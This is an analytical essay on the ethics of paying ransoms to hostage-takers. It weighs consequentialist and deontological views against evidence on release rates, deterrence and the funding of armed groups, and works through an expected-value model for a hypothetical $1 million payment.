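# Consequentialism and Rule-Based Ethics in Ransom Decisions: Harm to One Person Against Deterrence of Future Harm

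## The ransom problem and the three ways of judging it

A ransom is money that someone pays a kidnapper to release a hostage. Paying one poses an ethical problem because it can save the hostage but endanger other people. Kidnappers may conclude that hostages are worth taking, and they may use the money to fund whatever they do next.

Suppose that an armed group abroad seizes an aid worker, demands $1 million for her release and threatens to kill her if nobody pays. Her family, the charity that employs her or her government could find the money, and one of them must decide whether to send it. Nobody can be sure that the group will carry out its threat, or that it will release her if it is paid.

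The group in this invented case wants cash, but others want prisoners freed or a government's policy changed. A *taker* is any person or group that seizes a hostage and makes a demand, and a *concession* is anything the taker gets in exchange.

### What the payment may do

Paying the $1 million may free the aid worker. In *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’*, a survey of British and American policy, Briggs (2022) acknowledges that payment often brings people home safely, despite its problems.

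Paying a ransom may also encourage more hostage-taking. Deterrence means preventing an act by leading the person who might do it to expect no gain from it, and a ransom does the opposite. In *Kidnapping for Ransom*, a speech given in London, David Cohen (2012), then the US Treasury official in charge of countering terrorist finance, argued that each transaction encourages another, and not only by the same kidnappers. He noted that al-Qaeda's North African branch had passed on its kidnapping methods to other groups in late 2011. The average ransom that branch received per hostage rose from $4.5 million in 2010 to $5.4 million in 2011. The increase shows that kidnappers were driving harder bargains, but not that any particular payment caused another kidnapping.

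A ransom also causes harm through what the money buys. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives a comparison that fits the aid worker's case. Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed roughly thirty bank robberies to raise $1 million, while guerrillas in Argentina could get that much from a single kidnapping. This harm does not depend on deterrence. Even if every later kidnapping would have happened anyway, the kidnappers still have $1 million for weapons and wages. The victims may be people whom nobody in the hostage's country is thinking about. Cohen's examples are residents of southern Yemen and northern Mali, living under groups that had grown strong partly on ransoms.

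Finally, payment may lead takers to target people whose governments or employers pay. Cohen reported that the North African branch planned in 2011 to seize mainly Europeans, because it believed that some European governments would pay and that the US government would not. If takers choose this way, paying for the aid worker puts her colleagues and compatriots at greater risk. But Cohen conceded that refusal can also shift the danger, because if only a few governments refuse, takers may turn to the citizens of other countries. Jenkins describes what seems to be a similar shift in Argentina in the 1970s, when the government took a hard line and the guerrillas moved on to corporate executives. A government that counts only its own citizens could call such a shift a success, but someone who counts everybody would first need to know whether the total number of kidnappings had fallen.

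The size of these effects is disputed. Jenkins, for example, thinks that hostage-takers in conflict zones often grab whoever is within reach, with little regard to nationality.

### Between paying and refusing

The charity can do more than pay the demand or refuse it. It can bargain, since kidnappers usually accept far less than they first ask for. It can also talk without conceding anything. When guerrillas in Turkey seized four American airmen in 1971, the Turkish government refused the ransom, but US embassy officials still used the press to reach the kidnappers. The kidnappers, afraid of being surrounded, eventually let the men go and fled. Jenkins notes that officials in Washington have argued ever since over the difference between no concessions, no negotiations and no communications.

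A government can attempt a rescue. In January 2012 American special forces freed two aid workers, one European and one American, from gunmen in Somalia and killed all nine kidnappers. A rescue attempt can also end in the hostage's death, as when the American journalist Luke Somers died in a failed attempt in Yemen in 2014.

Someone can also pay the ransom and then pursue the kidnappers and the money. Cohen describes a case in the southern Philippines in which a mayor and his son helped negotiate an initial ransom of $45,000 for three journalists and their guide. Investigators later suspected that the kidnappers had inside help, and recovered about that sum from accounts belonging to the mayor and his son. Jenkins concludes that whether kidnapping declines depends most on what happens to the kidnappers afterwards. If so, paying a ransom and then arresting the kidnappers could do less damage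 than refusing to pay and making no arrests.

### Three theories and their first answers

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. The classic version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, adds up the good for everyone, subtracts the bad, and gives a benefit to one person the same weight as a similar benefit to anyone else. The aid worker's life therefore counts as much as the life of a stranger whom the same group might seize next year. Most people, however, will spend almost anything on a known person in danger (an identified victim) and much less on the unknown people whom a rising risk will harm (statistical victims). The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) calls this tendency a fact about human psychology rather than about morality, and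 an act consequentialist would normally agree. The theory's first answer to the case is that paying is right if it spares the aid worker more harm than it is likely to cause others and no third option does better, so it gives no verdict without estimates of those harms.

Rule consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Hooker (2000), in *Ideal Code, Real World*, speaks of "internalization", meaning that people take a rule to heart and do not merely obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) points out that the acceptance of a rule has incentive and deterrent effects beyond the acts that comply with it. If hostage takers know that nobody will pay, the rule can deter them before anyone makes a demand. Rule consequentialism therefore probably favors refusal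 initially, even if a quiet payment for this one aid worker would do more good than harm, though a rule with exceptions might turn out to do better than a flat ban.

Deontology is a family of views on which duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking them would do more good. In this case, it initially supports both paying and refusing. On many versions, people owe special duties to those close to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a parent who may save his own child instead of two others. Such duties support paying, at least if the payer is the hostage's family, and perhaps if it is the charity that sent her there. The duty not to become complicit, which means not sharing responsibility for another person's wrong by knowingly contributing to it, supports refusing.

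Many deontologists also distinguish doing harm from allowing it. This distinction does not obviously favour either paying or refusing, because the taker does the killing in both cases. Someone who refuses fails to save the aid worker but does not kill her, and someone who pays does not kill the taker's later victims either.

### Why the dispute is not consequences against principle

Writers on ransom often assign the theories to opposite sides. Scheuer, in *Terror and Morality*, a newspaper commentary, describes the dilemma as a conflict between Kant, who held that people must never be treated merely as means, and the utilitarians, who would sacrifice the individual for the greater number. Finkelstein, in the abstract of a paper on hostage negotiations, sets utilitarian deterrence against the individual hostage's rights and finds the conflict about as stark as any in national security policy.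 This division is partly right, but Scheuer himself contradicts it at the end of his commentary, where he suggests that Kant and Mill would both refuse to capitulate.

A rule against ever paying ransoms can rest on a prediction about what payment will lead to. The British government says it refuses to pay because ransoms fuel terrorism and encourage further kidnaps. The Prindle Institute's *The Poland-Belarus Border Crisis*, an essay on blackmail, observes that this argument is about outcomes and depends on an empirical premise. The philosopher Moen argued similarly about a Danish family held by Somali pirates. He held that refusing to pay would do great human harm, but that paying would do more because it encourages piracy. If the prediction is wrong for a particular hostage-taker, this reason for refusing no longer applies.

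But someone can accept that paying for this aid worker would do more good than harm and still refuse, because a rule against payment works only if people follow it in cases like hers. Cohen draws on this reasoning in the speech, arguing that kidnappers must *consistently* fail to get what they want. The refusal is then based on the effects of the rule, so expecting one payment to do more good than harm does not overturn it.

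Refusal can also rest on a duty. In *Kidnapped*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Howard argues that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder gives it an obligation to pay, though other considerations can defeat that obligation. Howard finds the objection that paying endangers other citizens abroad too weak to defeat it. However, Howard argues that complicity in the injustices the ransom funds does defeat it, so paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to them. Howard therefore largely opposes payment, but rejects the argument from deterrence that officials most often give.

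The case for paying also draws on both duty and predicted consequences. The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do* argues that the state's duty to uphold each citizen's right to life creates a presumption in favour of payment. That presumption gives way if the price is too high or there is no reason to expect a release. Briggs argues from predicted consequences, saying that hostage-takers can use a hostage for propaganda if they cannot get a ransom for her, and that a quiet payment might on balance have been the better tactic against a group such as Islamic State.

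It matters which of these reasons somebody holds, because different evidence bears on each. A convincing study showing that refusal does not deter would badly weaken the British government's second reason but would not affect Howard's objection.

### How refusal became policy

For a long time people regarded ransoming captives as a good deed. Jenkins describes how American churches in Atlantic ports collected "redemption money" for sailors held by the Barbary pirates of North Africa. Some captives died before the money reached them, and unused funds helped support Trinity Church in New York. The young US government also paid, before it went to war with the pirates and as part of a settlement afterwards.

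The modern *no-concessions policy*, a government's declared refusal to give anything in return for hostages, began almost by accident. When guerrillas seized the US ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Washington's position was that the host country had to do whatever would get him back, and Brazil released fifteen prisoners. The next year the Tupamaros kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American official in Uruguay. According to Jenkins, American representatives pressed for negotiation and amnesties, and Washington considered a ransom disguised as a reward for information before the kidnappers killed Mitrione. Many other accounts say instead that the United States backed Uruguay's refusal to deal. The main American worry in these years was that host governments would leave the problem to Washington, and deterrence became the main concern only later.

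On 1 March 1973 eight gunmen from the Palestinian group Black September stormed a diplomatic reception at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. They seized the American ambassador, Cleo Noel, his deputy George Curtis Moore and the Belgian chargé d'affaires, Guy Eid (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Among their demands was freedom for Sirhan Sirhan, the assassin of Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this the next day, he said of giving in to blackmail that "we cannot do so and we will not do so" (*The President's News Conference*, 1973). Hours later the gunmen killed all three men. The transcript shows that Nixon refused to pay but said in the same answer that an American official was on his way for discussions, so Briggs is wrong to report that he ruled out negotiation. Nixon's reply to a question about one prisoner became a general policy. Britain took much the same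 position. In 1979 the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, told UK Parliament that successive governments had tried to save innocent lives without acceding to terrorists' demands.

The American reasons have since shifted, according to Jenkins, from staying out of direct negotiations, to deterring kidnappers, to denying terrorists money. Practice has not always matched policy, most notoriously in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free hostages in Lebanon.

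The sharpest contrast between national policies came in Syria. In 2013 and 2014 Islamic State captured around twenty Western hostages and demanded money from their families. According to Briggs, every government concerned except the British and American ones paid. The French and Spanish captives went home. Islamic State murdered the American journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff, the American aid worker Peter Kassig, and the British aid workers David Haines and Alan Henning. Foley's killers gave American air strikes as their reason, but The Independent's *Should America pay Isis ransom money to free hostages like James Foley?* argued that a ransom would probably have saved him, since the demands for money continued after the strikes.

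Policy may not explain the whole difference, because Islamic State had particular reasons to kill Americans on film. France also did not always give in. When an Algerian jihadist group seized the French tourist Hervé Gourdel in September 2014, it demanded that France withdraw from the air campaign. *West versus Islamic State*, a commentary on the ransom dilemma, records that France refused and that the group beheaded him. These cases also don't show how many people hostage-takers would have seized under a different policy, and much of the argument for refusing the aid worker's ransom depends on that number.

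So a judgement on her case has to start with the evidence on whether payment leads to more hostage-taking. Given an estimate, one can weigh the consequences of the single $1 million payment, then ask whether a commitment made before the kidnapping would have changed the taker's plans, and which general rule on ransoms would do most good. The next step is to judge both payment and refusal by duties and rights, which matter most where deterrence would require harming an innocent person instead of merely failing to save one. The last question is whether it matters who pays. Jenkins believes that the US government should not pay ransoms, but he has worked on cases in which private parties paid and sees no contradiction. Judging whether he is right requires working out what a family, a company and a government each owe the hostage, and avoiding some common errors in reasoning about all three.

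## Estimating whether payment leads to more hostage-taking

The question of whether payment "encourages kidnapping" combines several questions. The family and the charity will first want to know whether $1 million would bring the aid worker home. Everybody else has to ask whether ransoms increase the total number of people taken hostage, whether they lead hostage-takers to target citizens of countries that pay, and whether the money funds other attacks. Researchers have mostly studied one of these questions at a time. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from readers mistaking findings about which nationalities are targeted for findings about the total number of hostages.

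### Whether payment frees the hostage

Most of the evidence on this question compares hostages of different nationalities. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report from the American think tank New America, covers 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001 by terrorist, militant and pirate groups. Among those held by jihadist groups, 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Across all the groups, captors murdered 90 hostages, 41 of them American, although Americans were only about a fifth of the people taken.

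*Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, compiled data on 1,485 Westerners taken hostage between 2001 and mid-2015, of whom jihadist groups held 399. These groups released 85% of their Turkish hostages, 81% of the Italians, 69% of the French and 50% of the Germans, but only 24% of the British and fewer than one in five Americans. They executed 47% of the Americans and 12% of everyone else. The cases of David Haines and Federico Motka come close to a controlled comparison. Gunmen in Syria seized the two aid workers together in March 2013, and the same group held them in the same prison. Motka, an Italian, went free in May 2014, and Islamic State beheaded Haines, who was British, four months later.

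Neither study compares ransomed hostages with unransomed ones. Loertscher and Milton made little effort to record payments because they considered the public information on them unreliable. Both studies therefore compare nationalities, which differ in more than ransom policy. Jenkins points out that the years in question included the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the start of the bombing of Islamic State, so jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans. Even non-jihadist groups executed 15% of their American hostages, against 3% of the rest. Seven of the eighteen Americans whom jihadists executed were soldiers held by Islamic State's predecessors, and those groups seem unlikely to have sold them back. Without those seven, the execution rate for Americans held by jihadists falls to 11 in 31, or about 35%, still roughly three times the rate for other Westerners. Hostility also can't fully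 explain the difference, because al-Qaeda's leaders had named France as a target too, and most French hostages came home.

In *Advancing the knowledge of the terrorist hostage dilemma* (2022), a thesis at TU Dortmund University, Mertes more directly analysed what authorities conceded in terrorist hostage-takings over recent decades. Meeting even part of the takers' demands was associated with fewer hostage casualties and a better chance of safe release. Authorities may concede more readily to takers who seem likely to keep a bargain, so differences between takers may explain some of this association. The finding on partial concessions is still useful to the charity, which will be trying to pay less than $1 million.

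A hostage's chances also depend heavily on who holds her. Leaving aside one mass kidnapping of Turks, Loertscher and Milton found that Islamic State and its predecessors executed 45% of their Western hostages. The Taliban and al-Qaeda's North African branch each executed 9%, and Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, executed none. Pirates released 93% of theirs.

Jihadist groups carried out 73% of their executions within the first thirty days of captivity. Among cases that ended later in the first year, 5% ended in execution and 77% in release. Many of the killings probably came before anyone could have finished negotiating a ransom, which makes it harder to blame them on a refusal to pay, although a group that expects nothing from Washington might kill early for that reason. If the aid worker is still alive after a month with a group that wants cash, the American average is a poor guide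 to her prospects.

Rescue attempts have been deadlier when jihadists hold the hostage. Eight of the 42 Western hostages whom rescuers tried to free from jihadists died, compared with four of the 86 whom they tried to free from other groups. Pierre Korkie, a South African hostage, was hours from being freed for a $200,000 ransom when he died in the Yemen raid in which Luke Somers also died. New America blames a similar mix of policies for deaths among French hostages. In 2010 President Sarkozy's government decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and twelve of the sixteen French deaths in the database came after that decision. But France changed both policies at once, and jihadist kidnappings of French citizens jumped in 2013, so the death count doesn't isolate the effect of refusing to pay.

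### Whether payment raises the number of kidnappings

The main statistical case that concessions breed kidnappings is the work of three researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, set out to test the claim in Cohen's London speech that takers had come to prefer hostages from countries that pay. They used records of politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 and sorted the victims' countries into three cohorts:

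- the United States and the United Kingdom
- the European Union without the United Kingdom
- ten "Concessionaires", countries with a reputation for paying: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland

Eight of the ten Concessionaires also belong to the European Union, so the results for those two cohorts are not independent. Jenkins reports how often hostage-takers obtained a concession in each cohort.

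| Hostages' countries | Cases with a concession, 1978–2000 | Cases with a concession, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, hostage-takers gained more from American hostages than from hostages whose countries were supposedly more willing to make concessions. Jenkins suggests that the American figure includes concessions by other governments as well as the secret arms sales to Iran. The contrast is clearer after 2001, although even the Concessionaires conceded in fewer than a quarter of cases.

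The researchers analysed the kidnappings with a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. The Poisson distribution is a standard way to describe how often rare events happen in a fixed period. If kidnappings occur at an average rate of λ a month, the probability of exactly *n* in a given month is λⁿe^(−λ)/*n*!. At an average of two a month, about one month in nineteen will have five or more by chance alone, so a single bad month is weak evidence that the rate has risen. The rate λ can depend on other things, such as whether hostage-takers have recently won concessions. A changepoint is a date at which the rate, or the way it depends on those things, shifts. The researchers estimated these dates from the data instead of choosing them in advance. "Bayesian" means that they began with a range of possible values and used the data to narrow it. The result is a spread of more and less probable values,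 which a median can summarise.

Brandt and colleagues estimate that hostage takers' negotiation successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the cohort, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. Success here means that the taker got a concession, not that the hostage came home safely.

According to Jenkins, concessions raised the median rate of hostage-taking by 80% for citizens of the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for citizens of the Concessionaires after 2008. Brandt and colleagues estimate that the United States and Britain spared their citizens an 87% increase by refusing to make concessions.

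In the university's press release on the study, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Horner (2016) reports that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not pay. This presents an estimate of the effect of concessions within a cohort as a comparison between countries. Sandler says in the same release that "you're essentially trading one for one", meaning that about one more hostage is taken for each one freed by a concession. The percentages alone don't establish that ratio, because the number of extra kidnappings per payment also depends on how many kidnappings there were to begin with and how many ended in concessions.

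A more serious difficulty is that concessions and kidnappings may rise together without one causing the other. A group that gains territory, for example, can both seize more hostages and hold them long enough to collect ransoms. Jenkins raises a similar worry, noting that al-Qaeda's kidnappers took a number of these hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. The European rates rose after 2006 and 2008, and the Algerian group that did much of this kidnapping took al-Qaeda's name in 2007. A changepoint model can detect a shift around then, but identifying the cause takes other evidence. Jenkins calls the findings robust but still wants a closer look at the surrounding circumstances. That seems to me about the right standard for anyone relying on the exact percentages.

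The history of particular countries also suggests, with complications, that concessions lead to more hostage-taking. After Brazil freed fifteen prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, guerrillas there seized a Japanese consul general and then the German and Swiss ambassadors. Brazil freed forty prisoners for the German and seventy for the Swiss. In Argentina, guerrillas first made a company pay for food for the poor, then began demanding cash, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. During the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran, the kidnappers in Lebanon released Americans one at a time and seized others, so that they always held some.

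Jenkins finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, though he admits that he is "on soft ground". Uruguay refused to free prisoners, but its guerrillas went on kidnapping, often for publicity alone. RAND's researchers found in 1975 that a government's stance on concessions had little to do with whether kidnappings continued. A ransom gives hostage-takers an added reward, but without one they can still gain publicity, a shield against bombing or a political crisis for an enemy. Liu and Eisner, in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* (2024), stress that a vast number of kidnappings are followed by no demand, and no policy on payment can remove the motive for those.

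The Latin American cases also support Jenkins's view that the kidnappers' fate matters most. Brazil had conceded and Uruguay had refused, but kidnapping declined in both countries, and in Argentina, by the mid-1970s because the security forces crushed the groups, often with great brutality. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* notes that this decline strengthened the belief that refusing concessions worked. In the United States, families routinely pay kidnappers, and the FBI uses the negotiations to gather information. Kidnapping for ransom still became rare there, with arrest rates close to 100% and severe sentences.

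Brandt and colleagues, however, found that casualties among terrorists generally did not curb kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. The two findings may not conflict, because killing some members of such a group differs from dismantling it or convicting its kidnappers. But they are a reason not to assume that what worked on American criminals would work on the group holding the aid worker.

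### Whether takers look for citizens of countries that pay

Americans head most lists of hostages by nationality, even though the United States, like Britain, refuses to pay ransoms. If hostage-takers chose their victims by ransom policy, one would expect few Americans or Britons among them. New America counted 225 American hostages since 2001, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British, and found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. In the Global Terrorism Database, which Jenkins used, the United States and Britain rank highest for 1970 to 2016, with 356 and 149 hostages.

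These totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody knows how many citizens of each country were within kidnappers' reach. If there were three times as many Americans as French people in dangerous places, equal numbers of hostages would mean that kidnappers were seizing the French at three times the rate. Loertscher and Milton acknowledge this problem and try to address it by looking at trends. If jihadists had learned which governments pay, kidnappings of those governments' citizens should have grown faster than kidnappings of Westerners in general, but between 2010 and 2014 they mostly did not. The German, Italian and Turkish figures rose roughly in line with the average, and there was no discernible increase for France, which the press often criticised for paying. However, jihadists took only 42 French citizens and 25 Britons in the whole period, and a modest preference for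 one nationality could easily go undetected in numbers that small.

The individual cases are more persuasive. In June 2015 gunmen in Nigeria seized Santiago Lopez Mendez, an Argentine agricultural engineer, from a field. When he tried to explain where he came from, they mistook "South America" for "American". Beatrice Stockly, a Swiss missionary, had lived in Timbuktu, Mali, for years but was kidnapped only in April 2012, after jihadists and Tuareg rebels began capturing the north of the country. Of the 27 French citizens whom jihadists seized in Africa, 22 were in Cameroon, Niger and Mali, and Boko Haram captured seven of those together in Cameroon. France's long colonial and post-colonial presence in the region may explain these figures just as well as its ransom policy does.

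The aid worker's occupation probably put her in more danger than her nationality did. People working for charities and similar organisations made up a quarter of the Westerners kidnapped by jihadists, or about a third excluding two mass kidnappings. About half of these workers were outside the main war zones when they were kidnapped.

Even if most kidnappers take whoever is available, a particular group may still choose its victims deliberately, so Cohen's report that al-Qaeda's North African branch planned to seize Europeans in 2011 may well be correct. Ransoms can also do harm when kidnappers are opportunists. In November 2009 a gang led by Omar Sid'Ahmed Ould Hamma abducted three Spanish aid workers in Mauritania and sold them to the same al-Qaeda branch. Hamma denied any allegiance to the buyers and called himself a businessman. A kidnapper like him may not care which foreigners he catches,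 but he has a reason to catch some because there is a buyer, and the buyer can pay because others have paid ransoms. Loertscher and Milton acknowledge that ransoms might lead groups to expand their kidnapping in general. So a charity that accepts their conclusion about nationality still can't infer that its payment would endanger nobody.

### What the money pays for

The least disputed claim against paying ransoms is that they fund armed groups. Briggs notes that some observers believe millions of euros from France, Germany and Spain significantly strengthened al-Qaeda's North African branch. Loertscher and Milton cite jihadist groups' own documents describing how ransoms funded their operations. According to Jenkins, ransom was a principal source of money for guerrillas in Argentina and Colombia and later for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen. He suggests thinking of a payment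 in terms of how many AK-47 rifles it would buy.

How much difference a ransom makes depends on the group's other income. New America accepts that ransoms have given terrorists large sums, but describes the kidnapping of Westerners as only a minor source of revenue for Islamic State. A million dollars would matter far more to a small group whose main business is kidnapping. The effect also depends on how the group spends the extra money, and there is very little evidence about that. Jenkins says that good information on the amounts demanded and paid is lacking, and that private kidnap consultants hold most of what exists. Without better information, nobody can confidently estimate how many deaths to expect from a $1 million ransom.

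The payer may not know who ends up with the money. Nigerian pirates kidnapped Wren Thomas, an American, in 2013, and a spokesman for the Nigerian navy called them common criminals. Thomas said that after his release the FBI told him the ransom might have gone to Boko Haram. A charity that believes it is dealing with a criminal gang could therefore be paying a terrorist group indirectly. New America argues, however, that negotiating a payment gives governments a chance to collect information for tracking down the kidnappers.

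### Why the studies disagree

The simplest reason is that Brandt and colleagues asked a different question from the others. An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that hostage-takers seize ten Americans a year while Washington refuses to pay, and would seize eighteen if it paid. Suppose also that they seize nine French citizens a year while Paris pays, and would seize five if it refused. Somebody comparing ten with nine would conclude that policy makes no difference to who gets kidnapped, yet in both countries paying adds 80% to the number of victims. Jenkins and New America are right that Americans have not been visibly safer, but a policy of refusal can protect Americans without making them safer than the French. Sandler says in Horner's release that Americans will be the top target whatever their government does, and would be targeted even more if it paid.

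The samples are also small. The Global Terrorism Database records an average of eight kidnappings of Americans a year, and between one and nineteen in any single year, so one gang's activity can produce what looks like a trend. A single event can also change a result substantially. The release rate for Islamic State and its predecessors is 79% when Loertscher and Milton include the 77 Turkish consulate workers and truck drivers whom the group seized and freed in 2014, and 47% without them.

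Databases give different counts of Americans kidnapped since about 2000: 84 in Horner's account of the Dallas study, 94 in the Global Terrorism Database, 168 in Loertscher and Milton, and 225 in New America. The periods differ by a few years, but most of the gap comes from what each team counts as a kidnapping and whether it includes kidnappings by pirates and unidentified gangs.

Secrecy also makes the effect of concessions harder to estimate, because researchers need to know who conceded. When the Tupamaros freed the British ambassador to Uruguay in 1971 after eight months, observers saw it as a victory for refusing concessions. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that President Allende of Chile had brokered a secret payment of £42,000. Anyone who classified the case before then would probably have recorded it wrongly as a refusal. Jenkins notes that some hostage-takers believe rescues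 and escapes are disguised deals, in which case even a genuine refusal doesn't convince them that nothing was conceded.

Government policy is a poor measure of whether anyone pays a ransom. Danielle Gilbert explains in an overview for Good Authority, a political science website, that families, employers and insurers, not governments, pay most ransoms. An American hostage counts as a citizen of a refusing country even if his company paid for his release. This weakens every comparison between countries and probably makes the effect of ransoms look smaller than it is. Gilbert writes that several think-tank reports suggest refusing to pay does not deter kidnapping, while a limited body of academic work suggests concessions encourage it. One of the academic studies found that private payments may have led jihadists to seize more Westerners. This is more relevant to the aid worker's charity than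 evidence about governments.

### What followed the Italian and Colombian bans

A legal ban ought to be a better test than a government's declared policy, because it also covers families and companies. Italy had 487 kidnappings by criminal gangs between 1970 and 1982, and another 25 with political motives. The government outlawed ransom payments, froze some bank accounts and barred Italian insurers from selling kidnap insurance. Colombia, where kidnappers took more than 2,000 people in some years, also banned payment for a time. Jenkins reports little apparent effect in either country.

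Jenkins gives no counts from before and after the bans, so this is an expert's interpretation of the history, not a measurement. The bans also had exceptions and were weakly enforced. An Italian family that reported a kidnapping and cooperated with the authorities could still negotiate a ransom. Argentina prohibited private payments, but its government rarely interfered, and companies there kept paying enormous sums. These cases are reasonable evidence that passing a law does not by itself stop kidnapping. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if payments stopped, because people in all three countries evidently kept paying. Jenkins fears that a ban mostly makes negotiations secret and makes criminals of the victims' relatives, whom few prosecutors would want to put on trial.

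### How firm the answers are

The table sorts the main findings by how much weight a decision about the aid worker could put on them.

| Question | Well supported | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does payment free the hostage? | Hostages from countries that reportedly pay come home far more often | How much of the gap is due to payment and how much to hostility towards the US and Britain | The chance that a given group will keep its word |
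| Does payment raise the total number of kidnappings? | Repeated concessions encouraged more kidnapping in some places, such as Argentina | The size of the effect, which Brandt and colleagues put at between 26% and 87% | How many kidnappings one additional ransom causes |
| Does payment steer takers towards payers' nationals? | Many kidnappers seize whoever is within reach | Whether some groups prefer citizens of countries that pay | Kidnapping rates per citizen present in the area |
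| Does payment fund other attacks? | Ransoms have been a major source of money for several armed groups | How much they matter to groups with other income | The number of deaths that a given sum leads to |
| Do bans on payment reduce kidnapping? | Loosely enforced bans have not ended it | Whether the bans in Italy and Colombia had any effect | What a ban that people obeyed would do |

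## Weighing a single payment by its consequences

An act consequentialist compares what would happen if the charity paid the $1 million with what would happen if it refused, giving later victims the same weight as the aid worker. Harm that would occur either way doesn't affect the comparison. If the group already has the money for its next attack, that attack is no reason to refuse the ransom. If kidnappers have learned from earlier ransoms that foreigners are valuable, the charity has to consider only what its own payment would add.

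The charity has to weight each possible outcome by its probability, so a one-in-four chance of a death counts as a quarter of a death. Some consequentialists judge acts by their actual results instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Buying the ticket was wrong if judged by its actual consequences, though Alice wasn't to blame. Paying for the aid worker would likewise be wrong if the group took the money and killed her. But the charity can't know the result when it decides, so only expected consequences can guide its choice.

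### The sum for the aid worker

Suppose the aid worker has a 0.75 chance of not going free if the charity refuses, and a 0.19 chance if it pays. These are the rates at which American and European Union hostages of jihadist groups, respectively, failed to go free in New America's database. If every hostage who doesn't go free counts as a death, paying saves 0.56 of a life on average.

Against this the charity must set the kidnappings that its payment causes. Let *r* be the average number of further kidnappings that one ransom leads to, and suppose that somebody pays in each of those cases too. If *r* is 0.5, the charity's ransom leads to half a kidnapping on average, the ransoms in those cases lead to another quarter, and so on. The total is

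*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r*/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. When *r* is 0.5, the total is exactly one further kidnapping. Each later victim has a 0.19 chance of not going free, so if only hostages count, paying is better when

0.56 > 0.19 × *r*/(1 − *r*)

This holds until *r* reaches about 0.75. At that point one ransom leads to about three more kidnappings, and the expected loss of 3 × 0.19 cancels the gain.

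The money may also kill people who were never hostages. Let *f* be the average number of deaths elsewhere that each payment funds. The charity's ransom and the later ones add up to 1/(1 − *r*) payments, so paying is now better when

0.56 > (0.19*r* + *f*)/(1 − *r*)

which simplifies to *f* < 0.56 − 0.75*r*. When *r* is 0.5, the limit for *f* is 0.185. The charity should then refuse if ransoms of this size fund more than about one death for every five payments.

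| Further kidnappings caused by each ransom (*r*) | Total later kidnappings | Later hostages not freed | Net lives saved, counting only hostages | Refusing is better if deaths funded per payment (*f*) exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.57 | −0.01 | Refusing is already better |

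The charity doesn't need to predict whether the later victims' families and employers will pay. If it pays and everyone afterwards refuses, its ransom causes *r* kidnappings, and each victim has a 0.75 chance of not going free. The expected loss is 0.75*r* + *f*, and the gain of 0.56 exceeds it under the same condition as before.

The true value of *r* is unknown, and the percentages that Brandt and colleagues estimated don't establish the one-for-one ratio that Sandler gives in Horner's release. If that ratio were accurate, each hostage who comes back would lead to one new kidnapping. Since 81% of ransomed hostages come back, *r* would be about 0.81, and paying would be worse even if the money funded nothing else.

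### How the verdict changes with the inputs

These numbers are illustrative, and payment probably explains only part of the gap in release rates. If payment explained half the gap, it would cut the aid worker's risk from 0.75 to 0.47, and the break-even value of *r* would fall from 0.75 to 0.37.

The kind of captor also matters. New America also gives figures covering every type of group, including pirates and secular militants. Leaving out hostages whose fate is unknown, 28% of Americans were killed or remained in captivity, against an average of 12% for all hostages in the database. If those were the risks of refusing and paying, the break-even *r* would be 0.57. With *r* at 0.5, one death for every fifty payments would be enough to make refusal better. The case for paying is therefore strongest when the captors are likely to kill hostages who aren't ransomed, but those captors also seem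 the most likely to spend the money on killing other people.

Counting "not freed" as equal to a death overstates the benefit of paying, because some of those hostages were still alive and may have gone home later. The calculation also omits the harm of captivity itself, even for a hostage who is freed after a year in a cell. If that harm is included, each further kidnapping does more harm and the break-even *r* falls, although a ransom may also shorten the aid worker's own captivity.

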